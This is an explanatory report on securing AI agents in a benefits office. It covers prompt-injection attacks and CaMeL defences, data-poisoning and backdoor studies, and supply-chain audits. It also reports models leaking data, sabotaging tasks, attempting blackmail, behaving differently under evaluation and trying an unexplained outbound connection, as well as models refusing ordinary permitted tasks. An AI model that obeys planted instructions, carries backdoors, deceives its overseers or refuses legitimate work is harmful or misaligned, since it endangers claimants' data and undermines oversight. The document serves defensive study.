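Some access rights are reasonable on their own but dangerous in combination. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent collect private data and send it out, as in EchoLeak.

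Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy input, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third item is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things. This matters in a benefits office, where an attacker may be more interested in changing a payment than stealing a file.

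The office's assistant would have all three properties if it read tenancy agreements, opened case files and sent letters. The office could remove any one of them:

- It could keep untrusted text away from the assistant and let it read only the rulebook and staff notes. This is hard to guarantee, because staff paste passages from claimants' letters into their notes.
- It could have an assistant with no access to case files read the agreement in a separate session and pass on a few fields, such as the rent and the number of tenants.
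- It could let the assistant read everything but only draft, so that a caseworker checks and sends each letter.

The last option fits the office best, since a caseworker usually signs the letters anyway. But the window that displays the draft could leak data. Willison notes that an agent can pass stolen data out by loading an image from a web address or by offering a link for the user to click, so the office should stop the assistant's window from loading anything from outside.

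Vendors also sell filters that they say catch hidden instructions, but Willison regards a filter that stops 95% of attacks as a failure by the standards of web security. If an attacker sent 20 documents and each had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, there would be a 64% chance that at least one got through. Removing a property works however the attacker words the instruction. But the rule mainly limits theft and harmful actions. Meta acknowledges that an agent that follows it can still give its user false information, and that people sometimes approve a warning without reading it.

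### Separating instructions from data

A more ambitious approach lets the assistant read untrusted documents but keeps them from influencing its actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on an earlier idea of Willison's and uses two models.

For example, the caseworker might ask for a letter telling a claimant whether she keeps her supplement. The first model, the planner, receives only that request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program to fetch the claim, extract the number of tenants from the tenancy agreement, apply the housing rule and draft a letter to the address on file. The second model, the reader, processes the agreement and returns the number, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the office's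 rules before each tool runs.

If the agreement contains an instruction to send other files to an outside address, only the reader receives it, and the program has no step that would carry it out. A rule in the interpreter could also block any letter whose address came from an uploaded document. The reader could still return the wrong number of tenants, so CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the accuracy of the answer.

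The usual test is AgentDojo, which the US AI Safety Institute also used for its hijacking experiments. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in that test while completing a comparable share of ordinary tasks. Later tests confirm that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks, but their results on ordinary tasks are much less favourable.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against hidden instructions that a language model rewrote over six rounds, guided only by how often each version had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard attack but let through 28% of the rewritten ones. CaMeL and a newer design, ROPE, withstood the rewritten attacks because they track where data came from, so rewording an instruction doesn't help the attacker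 if the office has written the rules correctly. ROPE, for instance, allows a sensitive value such as an account number only if it traces back to the user.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did. ROPE reduced that share by at most seven percentage points, but Ma and several of the same colleagues also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

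The wording of the user's request also made a large difference. PIGuard let through 54% of the rewritten attacks when the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list, and 17% when the user specified the action. Caseworkers can therefore reduce the risk by asking the assistant to change an address to one they specify, instead of asking it to do whatever a letter requests.

CaMeL can also fail when several agents share the work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One coordinated, one searched a database of job applicants and one sent messages. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator copied text from the database into its request to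 the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the applicants' details to the attacker.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and data, which the receiving planner can use in its program but cannot read. The researchers tested both versions on an adapted AgentDojo in which several agents divide up the tools, with 949 attacks on each model and setting.

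| Model | Attacks that worked, no CaMeL | Attacks that worked, CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary tasks completed, no CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
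| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The task figures for Fable 5 leave out 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, which the model refused to do, perhaps because the test resembles an attack. With the refusals included, its task score fell from 69.1% to 52.6% under multi-CaMeL.

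The loss is smaller on the two strongest models, but GPT-5.5 still lost about 21 percentage points, and it had resisted every attack without the design's protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that a good model makes the design unnecessary, because their attacks did not adapt to the model, and a large public competition produced successful attacks against every leading model it tested. The design's protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

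Most of the lost tasks fail because CaMeL has to plan before seeing the data. If a claim includes a second tenancy agreement, an ordinary assistant can fetch it, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if its planner anticipated it. In other cases, an agent could not find the requested records and returned similar ones, and the program continued with those. A benefits assistant that used the wrong month's payments would produce a confidently worded but incorrect letter. The interpreter can also treat a value as trusted when it depends indirectly on untrusted data, which is a known gap.

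CaMeL handles one request at a time, but an assistant with a memory may summarize a claimant's letter on Monday and reuse the summary on Thursday. *SPA* (2026) describes a successor to CaMeL for such assistants. The successor writes a complete plan before any tool runs and labels saved results, so that text from an untrusted letter is still treated as untrusted in later requests. An office that uses CaMeL without this protection should clear the assistant's memory between claims.

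For the benefits office, these designs suit repetitive work whose steps hardly vary, such as extracting rent amounts from agreements. They work poorly for open-ended investigations, where a caseworker's approval is still the more practical control.

### What governments advise

The six agencies are blunter than the researchers. They recommend that organisations use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also advise adding autonomy gradually and being ready to withdraw it. Under that advice, an assistant could answer questions about the public rulebook, but it should not read medical notes and draft decisions about a family's income, even if it obeys every limit described above.

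Some of the same governments allow agents more access than the guidance advises. The US National Security Agency helped to write the guidance, yet the agents that Pentagon staff build on GenAI.mil may work with sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5. An auditor who finds an agent handling such data should ask who accepted the risk and whether they knew they were departing from the guidance.

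The US still has no finished standard for identifying agents. NIST's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February 2026, mostly consists of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task, how to issue and cancel its keys, and how to apply zero trust to its permissions. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since released a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Until a standard exists, an office has to write its own requirements into the supplier's contract.

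### Whether zero trust makes isolation unnecessary

The six agencies apply zero trust to AI agents. This is the same request-by-request checking that Japan hopes to adopt for its municipalities. The agencies recommend a central service that decides on each request while the agent is running, and fresh proof of identity before every privileged action. They warn that an agent that checks permissions only at startup may keep using an approval the office has since withdrawn.

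Some supporters of zero trust argue that it makes isolation obsolete. A boundary protects a network only until someone crosses it, and the intruders in Operation Highland kept moving for years after they got in through a neighbouring server. If every machine verified every request, it would hardly matter where a request came from. The office could then connect its assistant to the internet and get prompt repairs and the newest models without losing any safety.

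Isolated networks need internal checks, but that doesn't mean such checks can replace isolation on connected ones. Zero trust depends on the service that confirms identities, and an attacker may compromise that service. The forged tokens that Storm-0558 made in 2023 would have satisfied any check that relied on Microsoft's sign-in service. A hijacked assistant also passes the checks, because its requests come from a registered agent acting for a genuine caseworker on a file she is allowed to open. The checks can limit how much the assistant reaches, but they can't detect that a claimant's document prompted the request.

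Isolation reduces the number of people who can try to defeat the permission checks. Anyone on the internet can try to exploit a flaw in a connected permission service, but only people inside the building can reach an isolated one. Isolation and permission checks also tend to fail for different reasons. A stolen token is useless without a route to the network, and malware that arrives on a USB drive still has to get past the permission checks.

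Supporters of zero trust can object that isolation delays patches and so weakens the checks. The objection is serious, and may be decisive for a system that holds little sensitive data. The agencies still recommend both continuous checks and isolation for agents, and the SL5 draft combines an air gap with strict access rules. The benefits office could sensibly rely on zero trust alone for an assistant that reads the public rulebook, and add isolation for the one that reads case files.

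### Insiders, including the model

All these limits depend on the people who can change them. Terry Childs, the principal engineer for San Francisco's city network, used his legitimate authority over it to deny the city administrative control of some parts. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, passed counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state. Both men were hired through an official process and did not need to break in.

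Vetting reduces the chance of hiring such a person. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues match the vetting to the access a job gives, from baseline checks at the lowest tier to interviews with the employee and their references at the top two. Monitoring also increases with each tier, and people who handle the most valuable models accept restrictions that apply after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest states, and ask whether laboratories will need government help. A benefits office can use government checks for its own staff, but it should also ask how the supplier vets the engineers who can reach its system.

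Two-person rules limit the damage if vetting fails. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most valuable models, and forbid anyone to work alone in the most sensitive areas. The office could reserve this rule for a few actions, such as changing the assistant's permissions, replacing the model, exporting case files in bulk or editing an income threshold in the rulebook. An insider would then need an accomplice, and an outsider would need to steal two accounts. An office with one administrator could ask a neighbouring agency to provide the second approval.

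*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending insider controls to the AI model itself. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. It argues that a model on a classified network matches the official idea of an insider, since it has authorised access and can do harm, deliberately or by accident. Most US rules on insiders, however, refer to "a person" or to personnel, so agencies may have no procedure for a model that misbehaves.

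In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and secretly used tools that their instructions prohibited. The memo acknowledges that such tests don't show how a model will behave in an agency. It recommends that the US government test each model in conditions that resemble its actual job, monitor it continuously, block harmful actions and define in advance which behaviour would lead it to revoke a model's access.

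The comparison with cleared staff works better for monitoring than for vetting. A background check looks at a person's history, such as debts and foreign contacts, and a model has nothing comparable. Testing has to replace the background check, but the six agencies warn that models may behave differently during an evaluation. However, an office can test a model on thousands of staged claims, which it could never do with a job applicant. Each update may change the model's behaviour, so approval should lapse whenever the vendor replaces the model.

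Thiergart and colleagues also count misbehaving models as insider threats, but their first draft has no measures specific to these models. The benefits office does not have to wait for such measures, because an assistant that can read only one claim and draft only one letter can do little harm, whether the cause is a hidden instruction, a mistake or a goal of its own.

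## Auditing the model, software and hardware before they are installed

Even an assistant that can draft only one letter at a time can produce thousands of wrong letters a year if someone tampered with its model before delivery. A supply-chain audit looks for such tampering by checking the origin and integrity of a system's model, software, hardware and suppliers. The office should do this audit before installation, while it can still easily refuse the delivery.

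The audit matters more the more isolated the system is. Thousands of customers and outside researchers use the same model on a vendor's public service, so one of them may notice odd behaviour, and the vendor can then replace the model quickly. Once a model is behind an air gap, only the office's own staff can see how it behaves. They have little reason to suspect it, since it came through the approved procedure, and an outsider who later finds a fault may not know that the office runs that version.

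Isolation also makes audit results last longer. An isolated office can test one fixed version of a model and rely on the results until it imports the next, whereas a cloud vendor can replace a model at any time.

### Sabotage and subversion

An auditor needs different methods to find sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. A sabotaged model may reason badly, fail at random or waste computing time. The office can detect this by running several hundred settled claims through the old and new versions and comparing their accuracy and speed. Banerjee and Aarne add that crude damage to the weights, such as setting many of them to zero, leaves clear marks that the developer can find by comparing the file with saved copies.

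A simple form of subversion is systematic bias, such as a harsher tone towards claimants from one region. It appears in every relevant answer, so testers can find it by asking many related questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", in which a model works for an attacker without any trigger and adapts its methods to the situation. In the benefits office, such a model might select, without instructions, which officials' family records a foreign intelligence service would want. Banerjee and Aarne think current models cannot do this but could soon be able to.

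Attackers can subvert a model in several ways. They can poison pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of public text, because anyone can publish text. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safety rules. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it further on smaller, mostly private datasets, so poisoning this stage usually takes an insider. An intruder could also replace the finished weights with a poisoned set.

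### How few documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models received proportionally more data, so the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

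The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, followed by random words. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers then gave each model 300 passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and measured how improbable its wording was. On their scale, a rise of 50 means visibly degraded text.

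With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers also poisoned the later training of an existing model so that it would obey harmful requests containing a trigger. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

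Developers can filter their training data, but a filter has to be extremely accurate to stop an attack that needs so few documents. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from the data for a model with 5 trillion weights. An attacker would then have to publish 250,000 documents for 250 to survive, which is still only about 0.0003% of the data. The calculation generously assumes that the filter discards no good text. Filtering did worse against Phantom Transfer, a newer technique that poisons post-training data. An AI judge could not pick out the poisoned examples even when researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

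The 250-document result has limits. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, and the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, and further training on clean text weakened a second backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting particular documents into a developer's training data, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

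A later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives training on clean data. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three small models, the largest with 4 billion weights, then used clean data to train each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string hidden in material the agent read. The other was an ordinary file path that contained a particular company's name and would appear in a user's own request.

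The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent attempted to run the program at least once. In the largest model, the ordinary file path succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. In the smallest, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%, so the backdoor worked more often in larger models. But it required roughly 500,000 documents, far more text than the gibberish attack did. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

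The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an auditor who relied on benchmark scores would have accepted them. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for its clean counterpart, and it never tried to run the attacker's program on a standard set of command-line tasks.

The file-path trigger is also worrying for an isolated office, because an attacker could activate it without getting anything across the gap. If the trigger were the name of the benefits agency, the office's own files would activate it every day. Inside an air gap, the model could not download an attacker's program, but it could still recommend the wrong decision. Hu and colleagues tested only one fixed action, and leave open whether poisoning can plant equally durable behaviour that adapts to its surroundings.

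### Tests of Chinese open models

To run a model inside an air gap, an agency needs a copy of its weights. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so several organisations have tested them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

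The language of the test can change the result. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and found that it agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A benefits office whose claimants write in several languages should test a model in all of them.

Newer Chinese models may resist attacks better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model also withstood more rounds of automated attack than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed US ones. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers in the same compressed form the developer seems to use. It first reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

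Official tests can be narrow, however. The GLM-5.2 assessment covered the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards against misuse, but did not include a search for backdoors. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking ability and related safeguards. An official who reads that a government institute has "evaluated" a model should check what the institute tested for.

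Booz Allen (2026), a large US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese AI models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, varying who the user appeared to be. In one test, each model coded an administration page once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. According to Fox News, Alibaba's Qwen wrote code with 130% more vulnerabilities for government users, MiniMax 20% more and DeepSeek 5% more, while Kimi's code was of similar quality for both. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models. It also reports that Booz Allen called the results a snapshot from a single experiment and did not claim to have shown backdoors or deliberately inserted vulnerabilities.

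CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1. The security firm combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of extra words and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 tests in all, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. Without the extra words, 19% of the model's answers contained vulnerabilities, against 16% for a Western open model, Lawfare reports. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities, according to The Hacker News (2025). CrowdStrike cautioned that this is a long-run average and that the trigger words do not make every answer insecure, SecurityBrief UK reports.

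An auditor could easily miss an effect of that size, and a demonstration with ten prompts would be too small to detect it reliably. By a standard statistical calculation, the office would need about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%.

It is often unclear whether anyone intended such behaviour. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere, a possible competitor of Alibaba, reported that a new Qwen model had tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing during a security exercise. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use outside tools, and the test environment blocked the attempt. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers thought the model had probably learned the behaviour from practice tasks that stored files on Alibaba's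 cloud. They also objected that Cohere's follow-up test had steered the model towards the behaviour. The office can refuse any model that tries to make a connection nobody can explain, without settling this argument.

Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that there has never been solid evidence for the fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors. There is better evidence that backdoors are easy to plant, and people other than the original developer can do it. Katie Paxton-Fear, a British cybersecurity lecturer, further trained an open model on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code that an attacker could take over. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this cost under $100 and took about an hour.

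An office has to trace every model back through whoever modified it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A model's name may not reveal its origin. Configuration files showed that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government partly funded, was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

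### What a clean test result proves

In behavioural testing, an auditor gives a model inputs and judges its outputs. If the office runs 3,000 staged claims and finds no wrongful approval, it can be 95% confident that the model wrongly approves fewer than about 0.1% of similar claims, because a higher rate would very likely have produced at least one error.

That confidence covers only claims like the ones in the test. A backdoor may go undetected if the tests leave out its trigger, and nobody can try every possible trigger. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, so trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 4,500 years. Testing the right trigger might not reveal the backdoor either, since the rare string in Hu and colleagues' largest model worked on only about one prompt in ten, even with 32 attempts at each.

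Testers can still try the triggers an attacker would find most useful, such as the agency's name, the names of its benefits, its reference number formats and future dates. They should submit pairs of claims that differ only in the suspected trigger and check whether the decision changes. This could expose a careless attacker and would also reveal unplanned effects like the one CrowdStrike found. It cannot rule out a trigger that the attacker chose at random and kept secret.

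An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's internal calculations, for example by training a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns that go with deceptive or harmful answers. Banerjee and Aarne say that such methods can often find backdoors that behavioural tests miss, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also warn that inspecting trillions of weights is expensive, and that attackers can design backdoors to evade the known methods. If a vendor keeps its weights secret, the office has to rely on the vendor, or on a government laboratory that the vendor trusts, to do this work.

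Anyone selling a backdoor scanner should supply its detection rate and false-alarm rate, measured on models that the seller did not prepare. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and that one model in 100 has a backdoor. Of 1,000 models, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50, so roughly six alarms in seven would be false. About one in 1,000 of the models that passed would still have a backdoor, a tenth of the original risk, provided that the attacker had not designed the backdoor to evade that scanner.

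Even if the audit finds nothing, the office still needs the access limits it would place on a suspect model. It could also have a model from another developer review a sample of the first model's decisions. The second model is much less useful if both were built from the same original model, which is another reason to trace their origins.

### Packages, model files and serving software

A model needs other software to run, including chip drivers, mathematical libraries and a serving program that passes questions to the model. An attacker can tamper with any of these instead of poisoning the model. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in early 2024. The files used pickle, a format that can run a program as soon as someone opens the file. Developers added safeguards, but in early 2025 researchers were still finding malicious models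 that exploited the same weakness.

Attackers have also imitated the libraries. In late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of the test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and Python's standard installer downloaded the public copy instead of the genuine one. The false package collected user names, system files and files from users' home folders and sent them out.

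Current software can still be vulnerable when it loads old files. Smith and Ingram note that Keras, another AI library, has a safe mode that blocks hidden code, but the library may load older model files using the earlier, vulnerable method. An auditor should therefore check the format of each file as well as the version of each program.

Several checks protect against tampering at different points on the way to the office.

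| Check | How it works | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A short digital fingerprint changes if even one character of the file changes | Damage or tampering after the vendor calculated the fingerprint | Anything already wrong by then |
| Signature | The vendor signs the fingerprint with a secret key | Files from an impostor | Tampering inside the vendor, as at SolarWinds |
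| Component list | The vendor names every package and its version | Components with known flaws, and unexpected additions | Unknown flaws, and anything the vendor left out |
| Rebuilding from source | A second party turns the published code into a working program and compares the two | Code that someone inserted during production | Malicious code in the source itself |

A file's fingerprint has to come by a separate route from the file, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the fingerprint beside it. A component list is useful only if someone keeps comparing it with new reports of flaws. When researchers discover a bad package, an office with a list can find out in minutes whether it is affected.

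An outside party cannot verify a large language model by rebuilding it, as it could with a program, because training costs too much and usually gives slightly different weights each time. An office therefore has to rely on the developer's records of the training data and the versions saved during training to establish where the model came from. It can at least require the vendor to keep those records and open them to investigators after an incident.

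### Chips and firmware

Tampered hardware can undermine every software check, because the checks run on it. Firmware, the basic software stored in a device, starts before the operating system and may survive a complete reinstallation. Thiergart and colleagues require AI laboratories to detect counterfeit hardware, inspect devices physically and test them for tampering. They also want laboratories to list suppliers by how critical they are, buy from approved manufacturers and extend the same requirements to subcontractors.

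A benefits office can do a modest version of this audit. It can buy from an authorised dealer, check serial numbers with the manufacturer, and open a sample of machines to compare their circuit boards with reference photographs. It can also replace the installed firmware with a copy whose signature it has verified. Choosing the machines at random from the dealer's ordinary stock makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with one meant for that office.

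The office can also check the attestation record of each processor that supports attestation. This usually requires the manufacturer's online list of withdrawn certificates, so an air-gapped office has to carry in a recent copy. Staff can then run the same questions on old and new machines, with randomness switched off, and investigate any large differences.

These checks would detect counterfeits and altered firmware much more reliably than a malicious circuit built into a genuine chip, because attestation relies on the manufacturer and looking for such a circuit can destroy the chip. An office that faces ordinary state operations can reasonably accept the risk of a hidden circuit, but an AI laboratory planning for the most capable states may have to press the manufacturer for evidence of how the chip was designed and made.

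### Accepting one new model version

When the vendor delivers a new version of the benefits assistant's model, the office should start with quick checks that could rule it out immediately. It should not open any of the files on an important machine until they have passed these checks. The times below are rough planning estimates for an office that has already prepared its test claims.

| Step | What the office checks | Who does it | Working time | Reason to refuse |
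|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Origin | Developer, original model, later modifications, component list, and whether the law bars the supplier | Purchasing and security officers | 1 day | The vendor will not name the original model or a component's source |
| 2. Identity | Signature and fingerprint of every file | Technician at the scanning station | 1 hour | Any mismatch |
| 3. Contents | Malware, file formats and known flaws | Technician | Half a day | A model file that can run code, or a component missing from the list |
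| 4. Sealed trial | Attempts to open connections or read unrelated files on a machine with no network | Technician | 1 day | An attempt that the vendor cannot explain |
| 5. Ordinary work | Settled claims, compared with the current version | Caseworkers | 3 days | More errors than a limit set beforehand |
| 6. Hostile tests | Hidden instructions, likely triggers and bias, in every language the office uses | Specialist testers | 2 days; 10 the first time | A harmful action that the access limits would not block, or an unexplained change of decision |
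| 7. Release | Fingerprint of the tested file, checked again | Two officials | 1 hour | A mismatch, or either official's objection |

A routine update would take about eight working days and a first delivery about 16. For a system that handles payments or intelligence, a government laboratory should also inspect the weights. This inspection may take several weeks but can overlap with steps 5 and 6.

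The office has to test the exact file it will install. Vendors often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and Smith and Ingram cite research in which this activated harmful behaviour that the full version did not show. CAISI likewise warned that GLM-5.2 might give different results when hosted by other companies than on CAISI's own servers. If technicians compress the model after step 6, they should repeat the tests.

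Few benefits offices have staff who can run the hostile tests alone. One central laboratory could test each version for many agencies and publish its fingerprint, so that every office could confirm it had received the file that was tested. The US government has begun to centralise some of this work. NIST says an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, will support evaluating AI models at the purchasing stage. Each office would still have to test its own triggers, such as local reference numbers, because a central laboratory would not know them.

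The two officials in step 7 should work in different parts of the office, and neither should have run the tests. They should agree on the grounds for refusal before testing starts, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result after two weeks of work. If they refuse the new version, the caseworkers keep using the old one.

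## Establishing what the vendor can still do after delivery

An office that refuses a new version of its model can keep the old one only if the vendor cannot withdraw it. On a public AI service, the vendor chooses which versions run and may retire any of them. The office therefore needs to know, before signing a contract, what the vendor can still do after delivery.

### Five powers over a working model

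A vendor may be able to read what people type, change the model, make it refuse requests, withdraw the service and repair faults. The office would like to remove most of these powers, but it needs someone to make repairs. The table compares a connected service with two kinds of separate copy.

| Power | Vendor's own connected service | Copy on a government cloud that another company runs | Copy inside the office's air gap |
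|---|---|---|---|
| Reading use | Yes, as far as the contract allows | The developer can't, but the cloud company may hold logs | No, unless staff carry logs out |
| Changing the model | At any time | Only by supplying a new version for others to install | The same, and staff have to carry it in |
| Refusing requests | Through training, live filters and blocked accounts | Through training and any filters delivered with the model | The same |
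| Withdrawing service | Immediately | The cloud company could do it | Nobody outside can stop the copy, but the vendor can withhold the next version |
| Repairing faults | Quickly, for every customer at once | Through a new version | Through a new version, with extra delay |

The middle column shows that a developer can be unable to reach its model even when the model is on a large, busy network. The company that runs the cloud then takes over some of the developer's powers, so the office has to ask both companies the same questions.

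No kind of isolation removes a model's refusals, because training builds them into the weights. Suppose a developer trains its model to avoid graphic violence, and a caseworker asks for a summary of a file about an abused child. The model may refuse on an air-gapped server just as it would online. If an office had 20,000 family files and half a percent of them caused a refusal, 100 families would get slower service, and these would tend to be families in serious trouble.

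### Why the Pentagon excluded Claude

The fullest public test of these powers is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave its history in her August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement. The Pentagon's security agency nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

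In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

The Pentagon's objection was about who decides on lawful military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, said a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations.

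Two incidents increased the Pentagon's concern. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led its side of the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Anthropic had offered this as a way to loosen its limits, but a commander could reasonably object to delaying an operation for a phone call. Then an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The evidence before Lin did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality. Amodei later told the Pentagon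 the company had no objection.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and within a week Hegseth had designated the company a risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

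### What the California court decided

Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors.

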